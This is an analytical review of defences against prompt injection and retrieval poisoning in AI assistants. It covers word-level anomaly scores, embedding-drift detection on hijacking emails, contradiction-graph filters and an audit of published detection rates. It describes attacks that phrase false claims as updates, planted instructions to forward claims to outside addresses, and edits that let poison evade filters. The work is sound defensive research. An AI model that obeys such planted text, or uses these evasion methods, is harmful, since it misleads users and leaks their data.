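A sentence-level score doesn't show which word makes a text odd. *DiFA* (Qian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives every word two scores. The form score is the word's Mahalanobis distance from normal words, based on 16 numbers such as its length, its share of digits and how well it fits the two words on each side. The semantic score uses a neural network trained to rebuild the embeddings of normal text, and a second, smaller network trained to imitate the first one's output. A word gets a high semantic score if the first network rebuilds it badly or if the two networks' outputs differ.

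The two scores have different scales, so DiFA converts each into a measure of rarity:

*e* = −log[(1 + *N*) / (1 + *R*)],

where *R* is the number of normal words in the reference set and *N* is the number of those that score at least as high as the word in question. If 9 of 999 normal words do, the fraction is 0.01 and *e* is 4.6. A further small network decides how much weight each kind of evidence gets for each word. It learns this from artificial anomalies, made by corrupting normal text.

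Qian and colleagues compared DiFA with seven other detectors on three collections. TokenCore, the strongest of the seven on average, measures a word's distance from the nearest normal words.

| Collection | TokenCore, AUROC | Form score alone | Semantic score alone | DiFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.679 | 0.950 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Customer reviews | 0.827 | 0.789 | 0.908 | 0.891 |
| Grammar errors | 0.637 | 0.944 | 0.575 | 0.874 |

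Combining the scores gave the best average AUROC, although a single score beat the combination on two of the three collections. The semantic score was little better than guessing on grammar errors, which the form score detected easily.

Nobody planted instructions or false claims in these collections. The spam contains garbled strings, and the anomalies in the reviews include words of praise or complaint that clash with their surroundings. By contrast, every word of the portal sentence is spelled correctly and fits a page about expenses. DiFA is more useful for showing how to combine word scores. When Qian and colleagues averaged the word scores in each document, the AUROC on spam was 0.797. It was 0.895 when they took the highest word score and 0.907 with DiFA's learned mixture. Averaging dilutes a few odd words in a long text, much as a page embedding dilutes one odd sentence.

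### Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection

The most striking figures for a semantic-change score come from Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*. Their method, ZEDD, compares a suspect text *x* with a clean counterpart *x*′, using an encoder *f*:

Drift(*x*, *x*′) = 1 − cos(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)).

The data come from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people wrote emails to hijack an AI email assistant. Sekar and colleagues kept English emails that contained the word "system" and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each one to remove the attack while keeping the original task. They paired the injected emails with their clean rewrites and also generated pairs in which both texts were clean. They fine-tuned four encoders on a sample of both kinds of pair, labelling the clean pairs as similar and the others as not similar.

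To set the threshold, ZEDD fits a mixture of two bell curves to the drift scores. The curve with the lower mean represents clean pairs and the other represents injected ones. The starting threshold *t* is the point where the curves cross, after weighting each by its share of the data:

*w*_clean · *f*_clean(*t*) = *w*_injected · *f*_injected(*t*).

If the curves had means of 0.1 and 0.7, standard deviations of 0.1 and equal weights, they would cross at 0.4. If only one pair in 1,000 were injected, they would cross at about 0.52. ZEDD then adjusts the threshold using a search that caps false positives at 3 per cent and aims to flag about 50 per cent of all items.

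The test set had 51,603 pairs, half of them with injected text. The table's last column is calculated from the precision (the share of flagged pairs that contained injected text) and the detection rate, both of which Sekar and colleagues report.

| Encoder | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-positive rate, as reported | False-positive rate, as implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 90.75% | 81.78% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
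| Llama 3 8B | 95.32% | 94.75% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.55% | 94.45% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.46% | 94.52% | 2.2% | 3.7% |

The reported false-positive rates don't fit the other numbers. For Llama 3, a detection rate of 94.75 per cent means about 24,447 injected pairs were flagged. A precision of 95.85 per cent then implies that about 1,058 clean pairs were flagged, which is 4.1 per cent of all clean pairs. The accuracy figures match the implied rates, not the reported ones. Sentence-BERT's detection rates are also inconsistent, because its overall rate of 81.78 per cent is below the lowest of its rates for the five attack categories, 86.2 per cent. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 3 per cent, which is true of the average over the four encoders but not of Llama 3, whether its reported or implied rate is used.

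The design has more serious problems than these discrepancies. The main one is that ZEDD needs a clean counterpart to compare each text with, and a deployed assistant that receives an email once, from a stranger, doesn't have one. It could have a language model write a clean version, but that would add the kind of overhead ZEDD is meant to avoid. And if the assistant had a clean version it could trust, it could read that instead of the email.

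The counterparts were not always clean, either. Sekar and colleagues print one example for each of the five categories, and in four of them the "clean" text still contains a request to send an email to the attacker's address. The rewriting removed only features such as fake system markers, garbled characters and a claim to authority. An encoder trained on pairs like these learns, at least in part, to separate messy requests from tidy versions of the same requests, so an attacker who writes tidily from the start may produce little drift.

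ZEDD's encoders were fine-tuned on roughly 12,000 labelled pairs from the same dataset as the test pairs, made by the same rewriting process. The method is therefore not "zero-shot" in the usual sense of working without examples of the task, and the paper itself describes it as zero-shot only after this fine-tuning.

The 50 per cent target happens to match the test set, where half the pairs were injected, and this seems to have determined some of the results. When Sekar and colleagues loosened the cap on false positives to 10 per cent, three of the four encoders flagged exactly 5.4 per cent of clean pairs. A detector that catches 94.6 per cent of the injected half must flag 5.4 per cent of the clean half to reach 50 per cent overall. In an ordinary inbox almost nothing is injected, so a detector could reach the target only by flagging nearly half the legitimate mail. The cap would have to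 prevent that, but Llama 3 exceeded the 3 per cent cap even on the test set.

Finally, nobody attacked ZEDD itself, since the people who wrote the emails were trying to beat the challenge's own defences. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate text to get past the embedding comparison. Their results show that a tuned encoder can tell these emails from GPT-3.5's rewrites of them, which is much easier than finding an injected sentence in an email when there is nothing to compare the email to.

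### Legitimate text that changes the subject

Every topic score relies on legitimate text staying on its subject, and a lot of ordinary office text doesn't. *SegNSP* (Isidro, Cunha and colleagues, 2026) used 120 sets of minutes from Portuguese city councils, which contain 2,848 subjects of discussion, or about 24 per meeting, often with no clear marker between them. A detector that flagged every change of subject would raise roughly 2,700 false alarms on these documents. The paper's model finds the boundaries fairly well, with an F1 of 0.79, but even a better segmenter would only locate the changes of subject, and a planted paragraph adds at most two to the 23 or so that belong in a typical set of minutes.

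People also change the subject without warning. In a transcript that Solbiati and colleagues reproduce, a group is planning its next meeting when one member asks whether there is a cafeteria. Annotators marked this as a new topic, but *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models* (2026) notes that annotators don't always agree on such decisions. A defender therefore can't easily label a clean set of documents to calibrate against.

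Comparing each item with the whole host text fails for newsletters that cover unrelated subjects. Suppose a newsletter has *m* items of equal length whose embeddings are perpendicular because their subjects are unrelated. Each item then has a cosine similarity of 1/√*m* to the centroid, or a distance of 1 − 1/√*m*. With nine items, that distance is 0.67. If an attacker adds a tenth item on another unrelated subject, all ten, including the planted one, are at a distance of 0.68.

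Comparing text with the user's task works poorly for email threads. A request to summarise a thread has hardly any subject, so everything in the thread is about equally far from it. Under *PromptSleuth*'s rule, a thread where colleagues ask each other to book rooms and sign forms could look like a series of injections. A defender can raise the threshold for such documents until the false alarms stop, but then planted text on a new subject passes as well.

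One of the sample attacks that Sekar and colleagues print is a newsletter that announces a new mailing address and asks the reader to unsubscribe by writing to the attacker. A change of address is an ordinary topic for a newsletter.

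## What can contradictions reveal, and what do they miss?

A newsletter that announces a false change of address stays on its subject, but it disagrees with every document that gives the real address. Detectors look for such disagreements with natural-language inference (NLI). An NLI model reads two statements, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. Take the premise "Staff claim train fares on the expenses form":

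- Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, as with "Staff can claim train fares."
- Contradiction means that the two cannot both be true, as with "Staff cannot claim train fares."
- Neutral means that the premise settles nothing either way, as with "The form has two pages."

The model gives each label a probability, and a detector counts a contradiction when that label's probability passes a threshold such as 0.5. If the detector compares every pair among *n* statements, then

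contradiction density = (pairs labelled as contradictions) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Contradiction density has no standard definition. One detector may compare sentences and another whole passages, or they may use different thresholds, so their densities are not comparable.

A detector that compares sentences within a single text will mostly compare unrelated ones. A page of 20 sentences has 190 pairs, so a false sentence that contradicts one other sentence gives a contradiction density of 1/190, or about 0.005. An NLI model that wrongly flags 1 per cent of pairs would produce about two false contradictions on the same page.

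Passages retrieved for the same question are more likely to cover the same facts, and there are few enough to compare every pair. Ten passages make 45 pairs, whereas comparing all 20,000 sentences in the company's help pages with each other would take about 200 million comparisons.

A detector can also compare a passage with a set of trusted facts or with what the language model learned in training. This works even for a single passage, but only on subjects that those sources cover. For example, a model may have learned that Tim Cook does not run OpenAI, but it will have learned nothing about one company's expenses form.

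### Five passages and ten pairs

Suppose the staff assistant retrieves five passages about expense claims, which make ten pairs, and the NLI model labels every pair sensibly.

| Retrieved passages | Contradicting pairs | Density | Largest set free of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four true, one false | 4 | 0.4 | The four true ones |
| Two true, three false that agree | 6 | 0.6 | The three false ones |
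| One true, four false that agree | 4 | 0.4 | The four false ones |
| Five false that agree | 0 | 0 | All five |
| Four true, one false but phrased as an update | 0 | 0 | All five |

If *f* of the *n* passages are false and agree with each other, the number of contradicting pairs is *f*(*n* − *f*). Swapping the numbers of true and false passages leaves this unchanged, so the density, or share of pairs that contradict, shows how evenly the passages divide but not which side is right. The density also depends on how many passages the system retrieves. One false passage gives a density of 2/*n*, which is 0.4 among five passages and 0.04 among fifty.

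The row with five false passages is realistic. Kumar and Sahaym inserted *PoisonedRAG*'s five passages per question, as the attack's own code does, and took the five highest-ranked passages. On average, 4.79 of these were poisoned. On 86 of 100 questions, all five were poisoned, so no true passage was left to contradict them.

The portal sentence in the last row, "A new portal replaces the old form", can be true alongside a page that told staff to use the form, if that page was correct when someone wrote it. An NLI model may therefore label the pair neutral.

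### Keeping the largest consistent set

A density describes the whole set and doesn't say which passage to remove. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use the pattern of contradictions instead. Their filter works in four steps:

1. A language model answers the question once for each retrieved document, reading only that document. The filter drops documents that lead to the answer "I don't know".
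2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers. If it gives contradiction a probability above 0.5, the filter draws a line between the two documents.
3. The filter finds the largest group of documents with no lines between them. With 20 documents there are about a million possible groups, which a computer can check in milliseconds.
4. If several groups tie for largest, the filter keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents. The model then answers from that group.

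In the paper's example, documents 1, 2 and 3 form one such group and documents 1, 2 and 5 form another. The filter keeps the first group because document 3 ranks above document 5.

Shen and colleagues prove that this works perfectly under ideal conditions: honest documents never contradict each other, every planted document contradicts every honest one, the NLI model makes no errors, and fewer than half the documents are planted. The honest documents then form a contradiction-free group with more than half of the total. A contradiction-free group that includes a planted document can't include any honest ones, so it must be smaller.

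A second theorem allows for NLI errors but assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are planted. Let *m* be the number of honest documents, ε₁ the chance of a false contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance of missing a contradiction between an honest answer and a planted one. The theorem requires

ε₁ < *μ*/*m* and ε₂ < ((1 − *μ*)*m* − 1) / ((1 + *δ*)·*e*·*m*),

where *e* is about 2.718, *μ* is a constant between 0 and ½, and *δ* is a small positive constant. Under these conditions, the chance that a planted document gets into the largest group falls exponentially as the number of documents grows.

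With ten documents, two of them planted, and *μ* = 0.25, the limits are about 3 per cent for ε₁ and 23 per cent for ε₂. With 50 documents, ten of them planted, the limit on ε₁ drops to 0.6 per cent, so the guarantee requires a more accurate NLI model as the number of documents rises. The model that Shen and colleagues chose correctly labels about 91 per cent of ordinary test pairs and 70 per cent of a set designed to be difficult. Those figures cover all three labels, so they don't give ε₁ directly, but both are well below the 99.4 per cent accuracy that corresponds to a 0.6 per cent error limit.

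The proof also treats the errors on different pairs as independent. In practice, one oddly worded honest answer could appear to contradict all the others.

Simulations of small sets were more encouraging. With ε₁ at 5 per cent and ε₂ at 20 or 40 per cent, planted documents rarely got through until there were about three in a set of ten, or seven in a set of 20.

In the main tests, Shen and colleagues replaced one of ten retrieved documents with a false passage or a planted instruction. The table shows the share of correct answers on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, when the replacement was a false passage.

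| Model | Filter | No attack | False passage ranked first | False passage ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 64% | 43% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The filter restored most of the lost accuracy and reduced accuracy very little when there was no attack. But a single false passage is the easiest case for a majority rule, and genuine documents with the right answer may be a smaller majority than the total of ten implies. On average, only 26 per cent of the documents retrieved for a RealtimeQA question contained the right answer word for word. If the first step removes the others, two or three planted documents could equal the remaining genuine ones in number.

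In their tests with several planted documents, Shen and colleagues replaced the irrelevant documents with paraphrases of relevant ones, which gave the system more documents supporting the correct answer than a real search would. Even so, accuracy on RealtimeQA fell to about 52 per cent when four of the ten documents carried a planted instruction.

In another test, Shen and colleagues reversed each NLI verdict at random with a set probability. At a probability of 0.5, the verdicts carry no information. Yet with a planted instruction in the last document, Mistral-7B still answered 51 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 12 per cent undefended and 60 per cent with the filter intact. Most of the gain in that case must come from parts of the method other than the contradiction verdicts, such as passing on fewer documents and preferring those with a high rank.

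For larger sets, a second version of the filter draws 20 random pairs from 50 documents, favouring high ranks, and compares the answers that the model gives from each pair. If planted documents have 10 per cent of the total weight, a pair contains none of them with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and there is at least a 97.9 per cent chance that half or more of the 20 pairs are clean. Because of the weighting, a planted document's rank strongly affects whether the attack succeeds. On RealtimeQA, a planted instruction succeeded about 22 per cent of the time when its document ranked first and about 1 per cent when it ranked last.

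Shen and colleagues also tried an attack that exploits this version's NLI step. Its planted answer names both the right and wrong answers, and the NLI model rarely labels that as a contradiction of the right answer alone. When the planted document ranked first, it entered the selected group on 72.4 per cent of questions, up from 61.4 per cent. Accuracy did not fall, because the model often picked the right one.

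The ten-document filter took 0.61 seconds per question on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 0.17 seconds for the undefended system. Of that time, generating the separate answers took 0.27 seconds and the NLI comparisons took 0.03.

### Adding what the model already knows

A majority rule cannot identify the false passages when they are most of what was retrieved, so *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also compares passages with the model's own knowledge.

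Their system has two filters. The first runs on the document store before retrieval and removes a document only if two tests both flag it. One test uses clusters of embeddings, and the other compares the document with ten that the researchers had checked by hand. The second filter looks for conflicts. A language model lists the people and things in each retrieved document, the document's purpose, and the relations it asserts. The model then checks whether the document is consistent with the question, with the other documents and with what it learned in training, and answers only from documents it rates as trustworthy. The model assesses the conflicts itself, without using density or a graph.

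The table gives results for GPT-4o at the heaviest level of *PoisonedRAG* poisoning in the tests.

| Collection | Accuracy, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Accuracy, SeCon-RAG | Attack success, SeCon-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 11.9% | 81.8% | 83.6% | 2.4% |
| Natural Questions | 27.3% | 68.2% | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| MS MARCO | 30.0% | 64.1% | 89.1% | 1.8% |

The model's own knowledge probably explains much of this. The questions in these collections are general, and GPT-4o could answer many of them without any documents. The same check would help little with the expenses page. It could also reject true news, such as the appointment of a chief executive after the model's training ended.

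Si and colleagues tested what each filter contributes by removing them one at a time from a system built on Mistral-12B. Under the heaviest poisoning on HotpotQA, attack success rose from 8 to 25 per cent without the first filter and to 56 per cent without the conflict filter. The 56 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the paper reports 68 per cent accuracy for the same test. The two rates add up to 124 per cent, but under the paper's definitions an answer can't be both correct and a successful attack.

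The extra language model calls also take time. On heavily poisoned Natural Questions, SeCon-RAG took 1.06 minutes per batch, compared with 0.67 for TrustRAG, an earlier defence that combines clustering with a conflict check.

### A re-test with false positives

Neither paper reports a false-positive rate. Kumar and Sahaym measured one for their own version of ReliabilityRAG's contradiction-graph filter as part of their audit of published defences. They tested it on ten retrieved passages per question, up to five of which were *PoisonedRAG* passages.

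| Collection | Poisoned passages flagged | Legitimate passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 6.5% | 45.8% |
| Medical | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| Financial | 3.9% | 53.2% |
| Legal | 20.7% | 50.7% |

The filter's average false-positive rate was 0.420. On every collection, it flagged a larger share of the legitimate passages than of the poisoned ones, so removing the flagged passages left a higher proportion of poisoned text. The filter took about 7.3 seconds per question on a desktop processor, roughly 14 times as long as the perplexity filter on the same machine.

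As in the five-passage example, the likely reason is that *PoisonedRAG*'s passages for a question all support the same answer, so they form a large group with no contradictions. Legitimate passages cover different matters, and a few false contradictions are enough to break them into smaller groups. Neither theorem covers this test, because five of the ten passages were planted, while one theorem requires fewer than half and the other at most a fifth.

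Kumar and Sahaym's re-test measures a modified version of ReliabilityRAG rather than the published one. Their version scores the documents with a small NLI model, whereas Shen and colleagues first have a language model turn each document into a short answer. Short answers to the same question are easier to compare than passages that share only a subject. The results still show that a version using less compute can fail badly when the attacker plants several passages that agree.

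### False claims phrased as updates

An attacker with only one passage can avoid contradicting the correct passages instead of outvoting them. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied false passages that accept the established facts and present the wrong answer as a recent change. A language model rated how far each passage conflicted with known facts, from 0 (no conflict) to 3 (direct conflict), with 1 meaning a coherent update. These passages averaged between 1.11 and 1.28 on three collections, while *PoisonedRAG* passages, which just assert the wrong answer, averaged between 2.57 and 2.87.

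These low scores partly result from how the passages were made, because Wang and colleagues used the same known facts to write them. The effect on answers is better evidence. To measure it, they planted one passage per question and tested 45 combinations of five language models, three collections and three methods for resolving conflicts. The update passages had the highest attack success in 35 combinations. On average, they beat the strongest earlier attack by 9.7 percentage points.

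The table shows attack success on Natural Questions with AstuteRAG, a method in which the model writes out what it learned in training and reconciles this with the retrieved passages. The success figures include responses that present both the right and the wrong answer as plausible.

| Model | Direct false claim (*PoisonedRAG*) | False claim phrased as an update |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 71% |
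| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 11% |

AstuteRAG stopped most direct claims with every model, but its resistance to claimed updates depended heavily on the model, and GPT-5.2 was hardly affected. Wang and colleagues conclude that checking for contradictions is "necessary but insufficient" and recommend also checking where a claimed update comes from and when it took effect.

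They did not test ReliabilityRAG, which might do better because it compares answers. A passage about the new portal may be compatible with one about the old form, but "use the portal" and "use the form" are different answers to the question of how to claim a train fare. One planted update among several legitimate passages would then be outvoted, but so would a genuine update.

### Honest documents also disagree

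Suppose the company really does replace its form with a portal and publishes one new page, while four old pages still mention the form. A filter that compares answers finds four contradictions among the ten pairs of pages and removes the only correct page. A single false passage among four true ones produces the same graph, so no threshold or grouping rule can tell the two situations apart. Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that their tests never separate poison from legitimate corrections.

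Even the test data have this problem. Shen and colleagues used an existing set of 100 RealtimeQA questions, partly because RealtimeQA had not been updated recently and current search results might not suit its old questions.

Other disagreements are permanent. Two clinical trials can reach opposite conclusions about a drug, and both reports belong in a medical collection. A firm with offices in several countries may list 25 days of staff leave on one page and 30 on another, each correct for a different country. If the country appears only in the page's title and the detector compares single sentences, the two sentences will appear to contradict each other.

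Shen and colleagues note that their method assumes a consistent majority, which may not exist when a question has several valid answers. The filter would still keep one view and discard the rest. They suggest that a future version could detect several large, highly ranked groups and either summarise each view or ask the user what they meant. Knowing who published each page would also help settle some conflicts, but the statements an NLI model compares don't include that information.

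### Instructions that assert nothing

Statements can contradict each other only if they can be true or false, and an instruction can't be either. "Send anyone who asks about expenses to the portal" does not contradict the claim that the form exists. An NLI model will probably label the instruction neutral against every other sentence on the page, just as SONAR gave the planted request to answer in German a score near zero.

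Comparing answers avoids this problem in some cases. Shen and colleagues planted instructions to give a particular wrong answer to the user's question. A model that reads the document alone and obeys will give that answer, which the NLI model can compare with the others. The filter raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on RealtimeQA from 64 to 76 per cent when the instruction was in the last of ten documents.

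This check works only if the instruction changes the answer the model gives when it reads the document by itself. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that planted text could have no visible effect when read alone and take effect only alongside other documents. An instruction can also leave the answer unchanged and ask for an extra action. If the planted line on the expenses page tells the assistant to forward a copy of each claim to an outside address, the assistant can still explain correctly how to claim a train fare, and its answer will agree with all the others.

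## Do published detection rates hold up?

A published detection rate depends on both the detector and the injected text used to test it. Kumar and Sahaym traced many of the best results for RAG filters to how researchers had written the poisoned passages. These passages often had telltale features that an attacker could remove without changing the false claim.

### Copied questions and unusual lengths

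The code released with *PoisonedRAG* puts an exact copy of the target question at the start of every passage it inserts. In the expenses example, the poisoned passage would begin "How do I claim a train fare?", followed by an instruction for staff to use the new portal. Copying the question helps the search find the passage, but a simple text match can also catch it, because few ordinary passages outside lists of frequently asked questions repeat a user's question exactly.

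Length can also reveal poisoned passages. For the medical collection, most of the generated passages were 37 to 50 words long, and nearly all the clean ones were longer.

Kumar and Sahaym describe a set of poisoned passages by two numbers, which they call its construction profile:

- Containment is the share of poisoned passages that include the target question verbatim, ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces.
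- Length overlap is the share of poisoned passages whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean passages' word counts.

High containment or low length overlap suggests that detection may be too easy. Calculating both requires only the two sets of passages, not a detector. To find out how useful these features are for detection, Kumar and Sahaym built two deliberately crude detectors. One checks whether a passage contains the question, and the other flags passages with few words. The miss rates below are for detectors set to allow 5 per cent false positives.

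| Collection | Containment | Length overlap | Miss rate, question check | Miss rate, word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Financial | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.022 | 1.000 |
| Legal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.039 | 0.183 |

Word count perfectly separates poisoned from clean passages in the medical collection, but it catches nothing on Natural Questions, where clean passages commonly have 8 to 195 words and a poisoned passage of 37 words doesn't stand out. The legal figure for length overlap reflects the collection more than the attack, because every clean passage had been cut to 150 words.

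A filter that scores almost perfectly on the medical poison therefore performs only as well as a word counter. It may also respond to meaning, but the test gives no evidence of that.

### Twenty-one published evaluations

Kumar and Sahaym then surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning, checking the released code and data where they could. They confirmed that the poisoned text contained the target question in 8 of them, including the tests of SeCon-RAG and TriShieldRAG.

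Another 5 evaluations had a length or repetition cue instead. In one, the poisoned passages had 119 to 162 words and every clean passage had 100, so counting words gave an AUROC of 0.999. The evaluation of ReliabilityRAG is also in this group because it repeated its false text up to ten times within a document. That cue may have helped detection less than the others did, since ReliabilityRAG compares short answers and does not use passage length. Two more evaluations used poison without the question, and the published material for the remaining 6 does not show whether the poison had such a cue.

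Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they deployed. A detection rate means little without one, because a filter that removes every passage also detects every attack. Three evaluations tested attacks without the copied question, but they reported only how often the attack succeeded at one fixed threshold.

Attack success rates can also hide failures that a defence causes, according to *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), which compared answers to the same questions with and without a defence. Some defences led the model to give the attacker's answer where the undefended system had not. If a defence stops 30 attacks out of 100 but causes 5 new failures, the success rate falls by 25 points, and that figure doesn't show the new failures. The tests used adapted versions of the defences and only 100 questions per condition, so they are better evidence that this can happen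 than of how often it does.

### Deleting the question

The cleanest test in the audit is of RAGuard, a filter that Cheng, Sun and colleagues presented in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025). RAGuard retrieves three times as many passages as the model needs and runs three checks on each. It splits the passage in half and flags it if the halves differ unusually in perplexity, or if either half has unusually high perplexity. It also flags passages whose embeddings are unusually close to the question's, because attackers write poisoned passages to be retrieved. RAGuard removes any flagged passage before the model answers.

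The published rule for the similarity test seems inconsistent with its reported results. The cut-off is the 97.5th percentile of similarity to the question among 1,000 passages drawn at random from the store. Almost any passage that a search retrieves from 2.7 million would exceed that cut-off, so the rule should flag nearly everything. Yet the published false-positive rate on Natural Questions was only 0.028, which suggests that the experiments used a different reference. Kumar and Sahaym set the cut-offs from clean passages that the search had retrieved.

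Cheng and colleagues reported a miss rate of 0.038 for *PoisonedRAG* on Natural Questions, while Kumar and Sahaym reported 0.191 for their version. This gap does not show that either figure is wrong, because the two studies used different retrieval models and stores of very different sizes. Cheng and colleagues also concentrated on a form of the attack that optimises its wording against the retrieval model, which may leave traces that a perplexity test can find.

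A comparison within Kumar and Sahaym's own experiment is more telling. They deleted the question from the front of the passages that Zou and colleagues had released and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93 per cent of the edited passages, compared with 99 per cent of the originals.

| Defence | Miss rate with question | Miss rate without | AUROC with question | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
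| RAGuard | 0.191 | 0.763 | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| DRS | 0.854 | 0.930 | 0.539 | 0.450 |
| RAGDefender | 0.045 | 0.172 | none | none |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.000 | 0.070 | none | none |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer | 0.015 | 0.118 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

RAGDefender and TrustRAG decide which passages to remove without producing a score to rank. RAGuard's miss rate rose while its false-positive rate hardly changed, so its detection did get worse. DRS, the outlier score based on low-variance directions, performed close to chance even with the question present.

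TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up much better because they compare the retrieved passages with one another. *TrustRAG* (2025) describes a first stage that sorts the passages into two clusters by their embeddings and looks for a suspiciously dense one. This stage relies on planted passages being similar because the same process generated them. Five passages that support the same false answer are still similar after the question is removed. But if the attacker plants only one passage, there is no dense cluster to find, and TrustRAG leaves the decision to its second stage.

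Kumar and Sahaym also ran TrustRAG's released code on the original passages. When it filtered the top five results, as it normally does, it removed 99 per cent of the poisoned passages that included the question. Because nearly everything retrieved was poisoned, the model was left with no passages on 84 of 100 questions. This stops the attack, but the system can no longer answer those questions from its documents.

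Real attackers have a motive to include the copied question, so it is reasonable to object to treating it as a flaw in the tests. In the retrieval results that TrustRAG's code works from, deleting the copied question cut the average number of poisoned passages in the top five from 4.79 to 2.40. A filter that catches copied questions is useful against attackers who include them, but its detection rate can't be applied to attackers who leave them out.

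### When the ranking survives and the decision fails

Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer is the clearest example of a useless detector with a good AUROC. It is a neural network that estimates the probability that a passage is poisoned from features including the passage's length, embedding and overlap with the question. It made no errors on the original poisoned medical passages. Kumar and Sahaym then lengthened those passages to match the clean ones by adding shuffled words from clean sentences. The padding adds no meaning and leaves the question and the false claim in place.

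The AUROC was still 0.953, but at the scorer's deployed threshold the miss rate rose from 0.000 to 0.986, and 94 per cent of the injected passages reached the model. (RAGuard has the same AUROC on Natural Questions by coincidence.)

To see how both can be true, suppose clean passages score about 0.001, poisoned ones score about 0.99, and the threshold is 0.5. Padding lowers the poisoned scores to 0.02. A poisoned passage still scores higher than a clean one in almost every pair, which is all that AUROC measures. But none of the poisoned passages reaches 0.5, so the filter lets them all through.

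The false-positive rate stayed at zero throughout. A company that monitored its filter by counting complaints about blocked pages would have noticed nothing.

The length feature caused these misses. The network had learned from its training data that short passages are poison, so it treated longer passages as probably clean. When Kumar and Sahaym removed that feature and retrained the network, the miss rate on the padded passages fell from 0.988 to 0.026. The new network could still rely on the passages containing the question, and the drop did not come from any better analysis of the claims.

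Which feature matters depends on the collection. On financial text, removing the question raised the scorer's miss rate by 0.421, while matching the lengths raised it by only 0.014. On medical text, the increases were 0.009 and 0.983 respectively. A researcher who tried only one of these changes on one collection could easily conclude the detector was robust.

### A threshold that can be reset and a signal that is gone

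If poisoned passages still rank above clean ones, a lower threshold will catch some of them. On the medical passages padded with shuffled words, a threshold that wrongly rejected 5 per cent of clean passages cut the miss rate from 0.986 to 0.321, so about a third of the poisoned passages still got through.

A defender can set such a threshold from clean text alone, before any attack. Kumar and Sahaym tried this on poisoned medical text padded with ordinary clean sentences, which is harder to detect. Blocking passages that scored above a chosen percentile of clean text reduced the miss rate from 0.983 to 0.750 and raised the false positive rate by 1.47 percentage points.

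Changing the threshold does little when the scorer cannot rank poison above genuine passages. After Kumar and Sahaym both removed the question and matched the lengths, the scorer's AUROC on medical poison was 0.503, and the same percentile rule lowered the miss rate by only 0.029. The edits also weakened the attack, because the search retrieved only 18 per cent of the edited passages for their target questions. But on Natural Questions, poison made by changing the target fact in a genuine passage and matching the usual length lowered the AUROC to 0.518, and the search still retrieved 86 per cent of it.

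Defenders can correct a badly placed threshold with better calibration, but if the signal is lost, they need a different kind of evidence. They can't tell which failure to expect from the AUROC on the original poison alone, or from the miss rate alone after the attacker changes the text. They need both numbers, measured on the same text, along with the false-positive rate.

Resetting a threshold also assumes that the clean text used to set it resembles the text the detector will screen. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Beyond AUROC* with jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. These detectors use the model's internal activity instead of comparing embeddings. The threshold for one of them, MTK, was set on a tidy collection of written instructions to flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts.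 With Llama 2, MTK flagged 23.6 per cent of harmless prompts that real people had typed into a chatbot. Recalibrating on real prompts controlled false positives better, but it revealed that the detectors mostly missed some kinds of attack despite a high AUROC.

### How much weight the audit can bear

Kumar and Sahaym ran small tests, using four collections of about 21,000 to 34,000 passages, with 40 test questions each and one retrieval model. They re-implemented seven of the published defences themselves, and also ran the original code for only two of them, TrustRAG and RAGDefender. They had already corrected an error in their version of DRS. They regenerated the poisoned passages from published templates, except those for Natural Questions.

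The construction profile is also a rough guide. It gave a fair idea of which collections would make detection look easy, but that pattern comes from only four observations. Among 90 cases, each combining one collection, one attack and one defence, the profile got the direction wrong in 40, so it can't be used to predict how a particular filter will do. A good profile also doesn't guarantee a hard test, because the poison may have other giveaways that nobody has measured.

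The scorer's collapse is partly due to a flaw in that particular model. A set of decision trees trained on the same features missed none of the padded medical passages but, like the scorer, missed all of them once both cues were gone.

The survey of 21 evaluations and the test that deleted the question are more reliable. The survey draws mainly on other researchers' published work, and the test used the original attackers' text with only the question removed. The size of RAGuard's decline is still uncertain, because it was measured on a re-implementation and the original code could give a different figure.

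### Trained classifiers have a similar problem

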